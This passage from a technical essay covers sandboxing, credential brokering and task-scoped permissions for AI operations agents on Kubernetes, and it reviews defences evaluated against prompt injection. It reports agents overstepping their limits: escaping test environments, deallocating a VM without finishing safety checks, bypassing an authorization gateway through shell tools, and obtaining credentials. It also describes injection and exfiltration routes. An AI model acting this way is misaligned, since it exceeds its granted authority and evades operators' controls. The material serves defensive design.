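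Someone may also forget one of these lines. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is an admission rule for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents. It rejects any sandbox that runs as root, keeps a capability, lacks processor and memory limits or mounts a service-account token automatically. It also blocks less obvious routes, such as mounting a token by hand or running a privileged init container before a harmless main one. The rule covers only Sandbox objects, not Jobs, and does not require a system-call filter or a read-only file system. An operator who uses Jobs would have to write an equivalent rule for pods.

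### Three bad scripts

If the model's script contains an infinite loop, the processor limit restricts it to one core until `activeDeadlineSeconds` runs out. Kubernetes then stops the pod and marks the Job as failed with the reason `DeadlineExceeded`. The harness can pass that reason to the model so that it rewrites the script. Kubernetes also deletes the pod and its log, so the harness should collect output while the script is running. If the loop adds to a list on each pass, the memory limit will probably end it sooner.

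If the script tries to delete every file it can find, the read-only file system protects the image's files, and the read-only mounts protect the script and the copied logs. The script can delete its temporary files in `/tmp`. It cannot alter the original logs, which are on another system, and it cannot delete pods through the API server because it has no token.

The last script reads the logs and tries to post them to an outside address, but the NetworkPolicy blocks the connection. The script can still print customer records, and the harness will add its output to the prompt. The model might then quote the records in its answer or pass them to a tool that has network access. Limiting the length of the output reduces this leak but doesn't stop it, which is a good reason to remove personal fields before loading the copy.

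### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The kernel enforces all of these settings, and an ordinary container uses the host's kernel. If a script exploits a flaw in that kernel, the settings no longer protect the host. gVisor and microVMs add another layer between the script and the host's kernel.

| Isolation | How it handles the script's system calls | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
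| Ordinary container | The host's kernel handles them directly | The whole kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles most of them and passes on a restricted set | The part of the host's kernel that gVisor itself uses |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own kernel handles them | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

Mehta and Agarwal chose microVMs to give each agent its own kernel behind a boundary that the processor helps enforce. Docker also runs its agent sandboxes in microVMs, which share no memory or processes with the host. An operator can still weaken this boundary by giving the sandbox access to things on the host, such as its store of SSH login keys. The keys stay outside, but a program in the sandbox can sign with them. Isolation also fails in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that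 AI agents under test had broken into other companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's broader review found more AI agent escape incidents*.

Stronger isolation adds delay. Starting any new pod adds about a second, according to the blog post that presented Agent Sandbox (Kubernetes, 2026). The example for Microsoft's cloud uses Kata Containers, which runs each pod in its own microVM. Its cold start is noticeably slower than an ordinary container's, according to the example, which gives no figure. This setup also needs machines that can run one virtual machine inside another, which rules out some cheaper types. gVisor mainly slows a script while it runs, because each system call takes a longer path. A script that opens thousands of small files will therefore slow down more than one that reads a large log file in big pieces, which takes few calls.

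A warm pool hides the start-up delay by starting sandboxes before they are needed. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that Google's managed Kubernetes service can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in one cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time to load the logs and the cost of the idle pool, because they measure only how fast the service hands over a sandbox that is already running. They matter most to a chat assistant that runs many short commands. An agent that spends minutes investigating an alert can tolerate a slower start, so the delay is a weak argument against using a microVM for that work.

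### The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project

Agent Sandbox adds an object called Sandbox to Kubernetes. Kuo (2026) formally announced the project in February in *Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1*, and by late November its documentation gave version 1.0.2 as the release to install. The interface for defining a Sandbox is still labeled `v1beta1`. A second group of objects provides templates, warm pools, and claims that let a user take a sandbox from a pool.

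Agent Sandbox provides less isolation than its name suggests. Kubernetes' *Overview* explains that it manages pods and leaves the isolation to software such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The introductory example names a container image but no such software, so on most clusters it would run as an ordinary container. For stronger isolation, an operator has to install the software on the cluster's machines and then select it with one line, `runtimeClassName`. The same line works in the Job above.

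These sandboxes are disposable only if an operator makes them so. The project is designed for agents that work for days and are idle most of the time, so a Sandbox has a stable network name and can have storage that survives a restart. The software can pause and resume a Sandbox or delete it on a schedule. A Job is simpler for a single script, but an investigation that runs thirty scripts on the same data might justify one Sandbox that the harness deletes when the incident closes.

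### Ephemeral containers and the live process

Kubernetes uses the word "ephemeral" differently, for an extra container that an engineer adds to a running pod, usually to bring in debugging tools that the application's image lacks. According to *KEP-1441*, the proposal for the `kubectl debug` command that does this, the new container can see the application's processes if the pod's containers share a process namespace (the set of processes visible to a program) or if the engineer names a container whose namespace it should join.

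| | Disposable sandbox | Ephemeral container |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In a new pod | In a live pod that may be serving users |
| Network | None by default | The pod's own, including any route to the orders database |
| Processor and memory limits | The Job sets them | Kubernetes does not allow them |
| Removal | Kubernetes deletes it after the run | Nobody can remove it while the pod exists |
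| Permission | `create` on Jobs in the reserved namespace | `patch`, and usually `update`, on `pods/ephemeralcontainers` in the application's namespace |

The three bad scripts would be far more dangerous in an ephemeral container than in a disposable sandbox. The endless loop would compete with the checkout service for processor time, and no deadline would stop it. The deletion script might reach the application's files through the application's processes. The script that sends data out would have the same network access as the application.

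Kubernetes' *Ephemeral Containers* explains that the built-in `admin` and `edit` roles deliberately omit permission to add ephemeral containers to running pods, so administrators have to decide who gets it. The UK Ministry of Justice also leaves it out of the standard role on its hosting platform, and a team that wants it has to propose a new role for review. *Kubernetes Ephemeral Container Added to Pod* (2026), a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, raises an alert when anyone other than a system account uses the permission, because an attacker can use it to run commands in a live pod and read its mounted secrets. An agent with this permission is not read-only in any useful sense, even if it intends only to inspect the pod.

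The session also leaves little behind for a later reviewer. CNCF's *The session that left no record* (2026) reports that the Kubernetes API does not keep the exit code once the pod changes and never records how long the session lasted. It also reports that Kubernetes does not store which container the engineer targeted, but KEP-1441 describes `kubectl` writing that name into the ephemeral container's definition. Either way, an agent's harness should save the commands and their output itself.

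An engineer might still need access to production, because a sandboxed script with no route to it can analyse only what someone has copied out. Such a script could not have found the unreleased database connections in the checkout process.

Debugging a copy of the pod is a partial workaround. Kubernetes' *kubectl debug* describes an option that creates the copy and changes it, for instance by adding a debugging container. By default the copy does not keep the original's labels, which Kubernetes commonly uses to route users' requests, so it would normally receive no customer requests. But the copy starts a new process, and a fault that builds up over hours under real traffic may not appear. It also keeps the application's configuration, so running it in production may mean starting another checkout program connected to the real orders database.

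Teams can narrow the gap in advance. If the checkout service publishes its number of open database connections as a metric, the agent can see the leak without entering the container. An engineer can also save a snapshot of the process's memory and load it into a sandbox, but taking the snapshot can pause the service, and the snapshot may contain passwords and customer records.

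## The case for keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The script that counts errors needs no credential, because the harness copies the logs into its sandbox first. Other steps in the checkout investigation can't work from a copy. The agent has to query the orders database while payments are failing, and it may look up recent commits on GitHub. Both require a login, and the easiest way to provide one is to leave a password or token in the sandbox, where tools such as `git` and `kubectl` normally read it.

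If a credential is inside the sandbox, everything else there can find it, including the model's scripts and any package they install. On Linux, for example, a process can read its own environment variables, a common place for tokens, from the file `/proc/self/environ`. Mehta and Agarwal of Microsoft mention a recent case in which someone steered a coding agent into reading that file, which contained a live API key. Packages have stolen credentials too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-backed agent logins, lists a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI assistants it found on those machines to search for secrets.

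Mehta and Agarwal's team therefore adopted the rule that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them".

### Why a list of permitted destinations is not enough

Limiting the sandbox's traffic to GitHub, the database and a few other services is not enough to protect a token left inside, because those are the services where the token works. Anyone who controls the code in the sandbox can use the token there or send it out through one of the permitted services. In a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, also listed in *Agent Authenticator*, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents running in automated build systems. The agents leaked the repositories' secrets through the code host, which they needed to access for their work.

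Restricting a token to one domain leaves a similar gap. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a runtime for coding agents, gives the example of a token that works only at `api.github.com`. An agent can still use it to post private code to a gist, a snippet page that anyone can read, because gists are posted through the same domain. A useful check has to cover the operation as well as the host.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also argues against relying on tokens with narrow permissions, since that assumes the model can't do much harm with a limited token, and models keep improving. This is only partly convincing, because a server will refuse an operation outside the token's permissions however capable the caller is. But a better model may find more harmful uses for the permissions that remain, and a copied token usually works from any machine until it expires. Anthropic keeps access tokens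 for external tools in a vault. A proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service, so neither the sandbox nor the harness sees the credential.

### One database query through a credential broker

Microsoft's team did not rewrite its tools. `git`, `kubectl` and `az` (Azure's command-line client) still ask for a login in the usual way, but each receives an opaque handle, a string that is useless outside the team's proxy. The same design, applied to the orders database, could work as follows:

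1. The model asks the harness to run a query that counts orders by payment status.
2. The harness requests a handle from the broker. The broker creates a random string and records which tool call, database and query it belongs to.
3. The harness runs the database client in the sandbox, with the handle in place of the password. The network rules let the sandbox reach only the broker's proxy.
4. The client presents the handle to the proxy, which compares the request with the record and refuses it if anything differs.
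5. The proxy obtains a login for a read-only database account that expires within minutes, opens its own connection to the read replica and sends the query.
6. The proxy passes the counts back and cancels the handle.

The password never enters the sandbox, so later steps can't find it in a file, in memory or in the prompt. The handle may well end up in those places, and four limits make that tolerable:

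| Limit on the handle | In the orders example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One call | It works only while this tool call is running | A leftover background script connecting later |
| One destination | It works only for the orders replica | Access to the customer database |
| One operation | It permits only this count | Reading the addresses in the same table |
| One use | It stops working after the query | Reuse of a handle copied from a log |

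A GitHub handle for one repository doesn't work on another repository or a public gist, and a handle for pushing one branch carries no administrator rights. A malicious package could still steal a handle and use it before the real tool does, but it could perform only the approved operation. The real tool's request would then fail, which gives the operator something to investigate.

To enforce these limits, the proxy needs logic specific to each service. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a simpler version, in which the sandbox holds a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` and a proxy on the host writes the real credential into a web request's header. A PostgreSQL login doesn't use such headers, so a broker for the orders database has to use the database's own protocol and check the SQL to enforce the limit on operations. A single `git push` over HTTP normally makes more than one request,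 so a proxy that limits a credential to one use has to count the whole push as that use.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes a variant in which the vault exchanges the handle for a short-lived token and gives that token to the caller, instead of making the call itself. This is easier to adapt to an unusual service, but code in the sandbox holds a working credential, if only for one call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter variant in which a custodian checks the permission and carries out the operation itself.

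### Credentials that expire

The proxy still needs a real credential, and a leak does less harm if that credential expires soon. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the token that Kubernetes places in a pod lasts one hour by default. Its audience, the service it is meant for, is the API server, which stops accepting it once the pod is gone. These limits restrict someone who copies the token out of the pod, but they do little against code inside the pod, which can read each new token that Kubernetes supplies before the old one expires.

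Kubernetes has no command for revoking a pod's service account token early, so an operator who no longer trusts the token has to delete the pod. Even then, a service outside the cluster that checks the token without querying the API server will accept it until it expires.

A broker can request a separate token for each repair with `kubectl create token checkout-repairer --duration=15m`. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* notes that the token may last for a shorter or longer time than requested, so the broker should check the expiry time in the token it receives.

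Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials to a program that assumes a role. If the program attaches a session policy to the request, the credentials carry only the permissions found in both the role and the policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that may list, read, write and delete files in one storage bucket. A session policy that leaves out deletion produces credentials that cannot delete those files. A broker could keep one role for the checkout service and request a read-only session for each diagnostic call.

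The session policy narrows the role's permissions, but AWS ignores the caller's own permissions while the caller is using the role. A junior engineer's request could therefore run with more access than the engineer has. To prevent that, the broker has to write a session policy that matches the engineer's permissions.

Operators can also use DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a key the client holds, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. The key also has to stay outside the sandbox, since a thief could otherwise take both.

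### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to exchange one token for another. The broker sends an authorization server a subject token, which identifies the engineer, and can add an actor token, which identifies the agent. It can also name the service it will call and a scope, which lists the kinds of access the new token should permit. The server applies its own policy and returns a new token, which lasts 60 seconds in the RFC's first example.

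If the broker sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. The service deals with the request as if the engineer had made it and may have no way to know that an agent was involved. If the broker sends both, the server can issue a token for delegation, which names both parties. For the orders query, its contents might be:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://orders.example.com",
  "exp": 1796480460,
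  "sub": "engineer@shop.example",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {"sub": "ops-agent"}
}
```

Here `aud` is the service that should accept the token, `exp` is the expiry time, `sub` is the engineer and `act` is the agent acting for the engineer.

If the first agent passes the task to a second one, the server can nest one `act` entry inside another to record the chain. The record doesn't limit anyone's authority, and under the standard, services are to ignore the earlier actors when they decide on access. A broker can ask for a narrower scope at each exchange, but the protocol doesn't require it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a program may receive a wider scope than an earlier party in the chain held. Cancelling the engineer's original token doesn't generally cancel the tokens obtained with it, which is another reason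 to make those tokens short-lived.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that signs tokens which each party can restrict further but nobody can loosen. The broker stopped four attacks that succeeded against the default setup, including token theft and a compromised second agent. The researchers tested only these four scenarios, on their own design, so the results are more a demonstration than a measurement, but they do suggest that the mechanism needs little code.

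Narrow tokens also do not restrict how an agent combines the permissions they grant. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email. This token does not prevent an agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

### Acting for a user without lending extra authority

A team normally shares one operations agent. If every request runs under the `ops-agent` identity, the agent becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Under Mehta and Agarwal's rule, the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. So if an engineer may read logs but not orders, and the agent may read both, the agent should read only logs when acting for that engineer.

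The harness has to apply limits based on the caller's role before the model starts work. In Microsoft's design, that role determines which tools the agent receives, which systems the sandbox can reach, which credentials the proxy may add, and which stored memories the agent can read or change. Memory access is limited because a user with few rights could otherwise store something that changes how the agent behaves later in an administrator's session.

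Microsoft's documentation for the product describes looser arrangements in places. The server enforces three user roles. Readers can view conversations, standard users can chat, run diagnostics and request actions, and administrators can approve actions. But the agent runs diagnostics under its own Azure identity, and the documented checks cover the user's role on the agent, not the user's rights to the data. As described, a standard user could get information from the agent that Azure would refuse to show them directly. Standard users can also upload documents to the agent's knowledge base, and those documents could influence a more privileged session.

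Connectors, which link the agent to services such as Outlook, raise the same problem. Microsoft stores the login of the person who sets up an email connector in a separate resource, so the agent never needs to hold it, which satisfies the rule on possession. But storing the login separately doesn't control who may use the connector. Unless the harness checks who is asking, a shared agent could send a message from that person's account at someone else's request.

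Azure SRE Agent's on-behalf-of flow, by contrast, adds to the agent's authority by letting an administrator lend it their permissions for one operation. Microsoft allows this only for administrators with work or school accounts. The flow also applies when an alert, rather than a person, started the agent.

Running an approved change under the administrator's identity brings back the confused deputy risk. A junior engineer may have requested the change, or a misleading log line may have shaped it, yet it runs with an administrator's permissions, which may be far wider than a restart requires. The administrator is formally the caller, but in practice the protection depends on the administrator reading the plan before approving it. A careless approval could damage only one service if the change ran under a narrow account such as `checkout-repairer`, but the administrator's identity doesn't limit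 the damage in this way.

Google gives agents their own identities and forbids them to use their developers' standing credentials. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that an agent with those credentials could bring down serving infrastructure worldwide after one errant prompt. Google also reserves some actions for people, which a server can enforce only if it can distinguish people from agents. Separate identities also let reviewers attribute each action to a particular agent. Impersonation tokens would defeat both purposes because they identify only the person. A delegation token is compatible with both because it names the agent as well as the person.

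### A test of a credential vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault of this kind on 27 September 2026. They work for Corvic AI and tested its product in the company's own tenant, its separate area on the platform. Code in the sandbox receives the names of connectors, each with a configured address, and the platform adds the credential to requests for that address.

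The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They set the expected result of each probe in advance. Some probes searched for the credential in the sandbox's environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of a request that the code had prepared. Others sent requests to unrelated services and to three echo sites, which return whatever they receive. The researchers also required one authenticated GitHub call to succeed, since a sandbox with no network access would pass every secrecy test.

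All 16 probes, in seven categories, gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the account although the code had supplied no credential, and the echo sites received none. The probes got no response from two addresses where programs on cloud machines can often fetch the machine's own credentials.

The FRED connector did not work because the vault sent the key in a header, and FRED requires it in the web address. The service rejected the request, but nothing leaked. The researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes, so the evidence that the vault can log in to a service comes from one connector.

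Sixteen probes chosen by the product's makers cannot show how often such a vault fails. The researchers did not test redirects from a permitted address to another address, or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over. Their probes checked whether the credential reached the wrong host, but not whether code could misuse it at the permitted host. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that code can use a credential without holding it, but it doesn't test the gist attack or the limit to one operation.

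Kenney and colleagues also scored the risk from eight threats on a scale of 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. By their own judgement, the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the risk from a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

### Objections to relying on a broker

**Services also return secrets as data.** An `az` command can legitimately fetch a key or connection string even when the broker works correctly. Logging in can also expose a secret. If a Docker sandbox configuration switches off the placeholder for OAuth, the real token enters the sandbox. Microsoft's pilot filter for tool output helps only partly, because pattern-based detection can miss secrets in unfamiliar formats. Operators can do more by withholding permission to read keys at all, as the `checkout-investigator` role does with Kubernetes Secrets.

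**The broker becomes a valuable target** because it holds, or can obtain, every credential that any agent uses. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. On 1 June 2024, it disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to its customers' stored secrets, and it advised them to replace their credentials.

The usual argument for keeping credentials outside the sandbox is that keeping them inside is worse. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials scattered across shell start-up files, configuration files that any user could read, and project folders. The team moved them to a proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can then send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys. The proxy also restricts the rate, size and destination of those requests.

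Keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox is a good defence against theft by the agent, but it doesn't help if someone breaks into the proxy. Containers in a pod normally share a kernel, so a proxy on another machine would be safer than one in the agent's pod. Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief finds in storage, but a broker that can issue tokens on demand is itself a target. However, the broker runs no model-written code, and a small program with a fixed job is easier to review than an agent. The broker also has to keep its clients separate. *Aegis OS* gives each sandbox a random token for its connection to the proxy, so that one agent cannot use another's identity.

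An agent can use a correct credential to make a wrong request, as the Azure agent did when it deallocated a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. The limit to one operation would confine such an agent to the approved action, but no broker can determine from a handle whether that action is wise.

Gold (2026) takes this last objection further in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*. Gold builds AI infrastructure at Clor and uses Clor's vault to give coding agents SSH keys for production machines, an email password and other secrets. Commands fetch a secret by name, so its value usually stays out of the prompt, but the agents can read the value if they need to. With this access, they can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which Gold would otherwise do by hand. Gold also finds the newest models much harder to trick.

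Gold calls it "silly" to treat hiding credentials as if it removed the biggest risk, because an agent that never sees an SSH key can still destroy a server if it has a root shell there. That is correct for a root shell. A broker that hides the key but opens an unrestricted session no longer limits the agent to one operation. Its remaining benefits are easier revocation, an audit trail and some control over access, which Gold concedes in a footnote.

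The case for giving agents the secrets is weaker. It rests on one engineer's experience with a trusted codebase, and Gold warns against opening an unfamiliar GitHub project with the same access. An operations agent regularly reads logs that contain text written by strangers. Better resistance to injected instructions would not have stopped the agent that obtained its own GitHub credential, since nobody had tried to trick it.

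## The case for permissions cut to each task

The `checkout-investigator` role limits an agent to one namespace, but an operations agent usually looks after several services. If it covers forty, its account needs read access to forty namespaces. During the checkout incident, thirty-nine of those grants only widen what a misled agent could read. Advocates of task-based permissions would give the agent the access each task needs when the task starts and withdraw it when the task ends.

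Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities on several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated build and release jobs) over-privileged. Idle permissions aren't necessarily useless, since an on-call engineer may need some of them once a year. But on an ordinary day, almost none of the permissions in a role written for every eventuality are needed.

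*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) formalizes the alternative. A task's authorization is a set of pairs (*s*, *tx*), where *s* is a tool the task needs and *tx* is an operation, such as read or write, that it needs to perform with that tool. The authorization starts and ends with the task.

Organisations have tolerated broad roles for their staff because nobody could write a new set of permissions for every task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this limit does not apply to agents, because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. Noyan trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions an office request needs, using 600 labelled requests at an invented company. Compared with an agent that holds every permission,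 fixed departmental roles reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%, and adding the model increased the reduction to 84.4%.

The second figure overstates the method's benefit because it also counts permissions that the classifier removed by mistake. Of the 100 test requests, 21% lost at least one permission they needed, which exceeded the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance. The experiment is stronger evidence that roles are too wide than that a classifier can safely trim them.

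### Where to make the cut

Few advocates would abolish the fixed role. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) keeps it as the upper bound on an agent's access and narrows the tools further at each step. The narrowing can happen at five points:

| Where | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|
| Tools shown | The rollback tool stays off the model's list until someone approves a rollback |
| Calls | The harness refuses any tool that the task's policy does not list |
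| Arguments | The log tool works only with the namespace `checkout` |
| Data returned | The harness marks log text as untrusted, so that it cannot determine a change |
| Sub-agents | A helper agent that counts errors gets the log tool but not the database tool |

For sub-agents, *Bounded Agents* gives an exact rule. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists the permitted resources, action types and classes of data, along with the combinations of actions that are forbidden. When one agent hands work to another, a program outside both models combines the first agent's scope with the second agent's role:

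*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The helper keeps only the permissions that both scopes allow and inherits every prohibition from either. No agent in the chain can have more permissions than the one before it. OAuth's token exchange does not require this narrowing.

### Progent: a policy for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call against a written policy. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In Progent's notation, a policy for the checkout incident might begin:

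```
allow  list_pods  when { namespace == "checkout" }
allow  read_logs  when { namespace == "checkout" and lines <= 5000 }
forbid read_logs  when { pod match "card-vault-.*" }
```

When the model requests a call, Progent works through the rules as follows:

1. It selects the rules that concern the requested tool.
2. It tries the `forbid` rules first. If the arguments meet the conditions of one, Progent blocks the call.
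3. It then tries the `allow` rules. If one matches, the call goes ahead unchanged.
4. If nothing matches, Progent blocks the call.

A blocked call normally returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the model can try something else. A rule can instead end the run or ask the user. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision.

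In Progent, people write the general rules, which stay fixed and take priority. A language model drafts the rules for the task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. If the logs then show database timeouts, the agent will need a query tool that nobody mentioned, so Progent lets the model revise the task rules during the run.

An injected instruction could influence that revision, so Progent handles it in two stages. The model first judges whether the latest call could justify an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then compares the two policies. The new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a narrowing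 automatically. If the solver finds a call that only the new policy allows, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

In the checkout example, restricting `read_logs` to the pods that keep restarting would take effect immediately, but adding the orders query would require approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policy. This protection depends on careful approval, but the approver may be a tired engineer or a setting that accepts everything.

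### How well Progent stops attacks

Most tests of these methods use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tools with 97 user tasks covering office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. The testers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads, then record whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, a later revision of Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. This result did not depend on careful approvers, because Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review brought it to zero.

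These figures are partly out of date, because newer models resist the same planted text much better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. The researchers therefore built a tougher test, in which a second model keeps rewriting the attack and learns only whether each version worked. Against GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and in 7.7% with Progent. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attack on that model, Progent was the only one that the rewriting did not weaken. With PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, attack success rose from 0% for the fixed attack to 28.0% for the rewritten ones.

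*Bounded Agents* (August 2026) compared Progent with its own system on AgentDojo, using the same model for both. Neither system let an attack through. With attacks present, Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, while the other system completed 58.8% and 86.7%. These differences were within the margin set in advance for equivalence. The comparison used an older version of Progent without the solver. Both systems ran on careful, hand-written policies, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model can write such policies.

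### Hiding a dangerous tool until the task needs it

Progent leaves a forbidden tool on the model's list and refuses calls to it, while *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) removes the tool from the list. Its description of each tool covers what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be on record before anyone may use it. For example, sending an email requires a record that someone has confirmed the recipient.

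At every step, the harness searches for the lowest-scoring chain of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the model only the next tools in that chain. The score is the number of steps plus λ times the chain's total risk, where a low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, which is 2 by default. At that setting, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the search selects a safe chain over one with a high-risk tool even if the safe chain is several steps longer. If the chain does need a risky tool, the harness hides it until the required facts are present and offers a tool that can establish them. If no trusted tool can, the agent stops and asks for a person.

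If the checkout service failed, an agent asked only to explain the failure would never be shown the rollback tool, while one asked to restore service would be shown it once an engineer's approval appeared in the incident record.

Iyer and Babu ran seven models through 240 attack trials each. With a filter that ignored risk, every model made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials. With the full method, none did, and the models still completed all the tasks that legitimately needed a high-risk tool. The identical 25% rate across seven very different models suggests that the test measured the filter, not the models. The rate also matches the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut. When they let an injected instruction forge the fact that the full method requires, the rate returned to 25%.

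Much therefore depends on what counts as a fact. In the benchmark, reading a file is enough to record its deletion as approved. That would be a poor rule in production, where approval should come from a person or from a system the agent cannot write to.

### A role binding that lasts for one incident

Hiding or refusing tools does not restrict an agent that can reach the same system another way. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected two agent programs to a separate gateway that authorizes tool calls but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the request never reached the gateway. An operations agent with a shell and `kubectl` can bypass a gateway in the same way, so the server also has to enforce the task's limits.

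The `checkout-investigator` role can stay in place permanently if its binding to the agent's account exists only during an incident:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: incident-4127-investigator
  namespace: checkout
  labels:
    cleanup.kyverno.io/ttl: 30m
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: ops-agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
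  kind: Role
  name: checkout-investigator
```

Kubernetes cannot expire this binding by itself, because a binding has no expiry field and the timer that deletes finished Jobs does not apply to it. Exoscale, a cloud provider, says in its training material that Kubernetes has no built-in way to delete an object based on an expiry annotation, and suggests an external controller. The label above is for Kyverno, a policy controller that operators install in a cluster. Kyverno deletes the binding when the time is up, if the operator has given it permission. *Zero Trust in Practice* demonstrates this method with a 60-minute limit.

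The incident could then run like this:

1. The alert opens incident 4127, and the incident system creates the binding. The agent has no permission to create bindings.
2. The agent lists the pods and reads the logs in `checkout`. The API server refuses its requests for any other namespace.
3. After 30 minutes Kyverno deletes the binding, and the agent's next request gets a 403 error.
4. If the incident is still open, the on-call engineer approves a new binding.

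The incident number in the name helps a reviewer match the access to its reason. jitsudo's *Kubernetes Provider*, documentation for a small tool that grants people temporary access, describes nearly the same arrangement. The tool names each binding after the access request and checks whether the binding still exists, in case someone has deleted it by hand.

If Kyverno is down, this design leaves the binding and its access in place, whereas a token carries its own expiry time. But an account that still has its binding can use the next token it receives, so operators should use both expiring tokens and automatic binding removal, and raise an alert for any incident binding older than its limit. Kubernetes also checks permissions when a request begins, so a log stream that the agent opened in the 29th minute can continue after the binding is gone.

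The incident system also becomes a target because it grants access. Kubernetes normally stops an account from granting permissions it does not hold. An operator can make an exception with the verb `bind`, and should limit that exception to the one role. The binding still cannot restrict log reads to the last hour, and the orders database needs its own temporary login.

### What the restrictions cost

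A policy that blocks everything would stop every attack, so the number of legitimate tasks that agents still complete matters as much as the attack rate. Kodathala's gateway checks who sent the user's latest message and whether that person may make the requested call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses information-flow rules, which label every piece of data by secrecy and trustworthiness and reject any plan in which untrusted data would steer a sensitive action.

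| Method | Test | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo | At most 11% for any type of task | Up to 7 points lower |
| *Bounded Agents* | AgentDojo, 949 pairs of task and attack | 0% for data theft, in a separate test that forced the attacker's call | 8.6 points lower with simulated human approval, 13.9 without |
| aiAuthZ | Kodathala, AgentDojo banking, 20 pairs per condition | 0% before and after | 100% before, 80% after |
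| SPA | Girrens and Wang, all of AgentDojo | 0.4% before, 0% after | 53.0% before, 29.0% after |

The 20-point loss in the aiAuthZ test came from a single refusal. The policy permitted payments only to known payees, and it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. A loss that large from one refusal implies a very small set of distinct tasks, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Still, an allowlist built from past behaviour will make the same type of mistake during incidents, which often require something nobody has needed before, such as a log from a service that joined the checkout path last week. Both models in the test had already resisted the attacks unaided, and Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway made things worse overall for the model with no successful attacks to remove.

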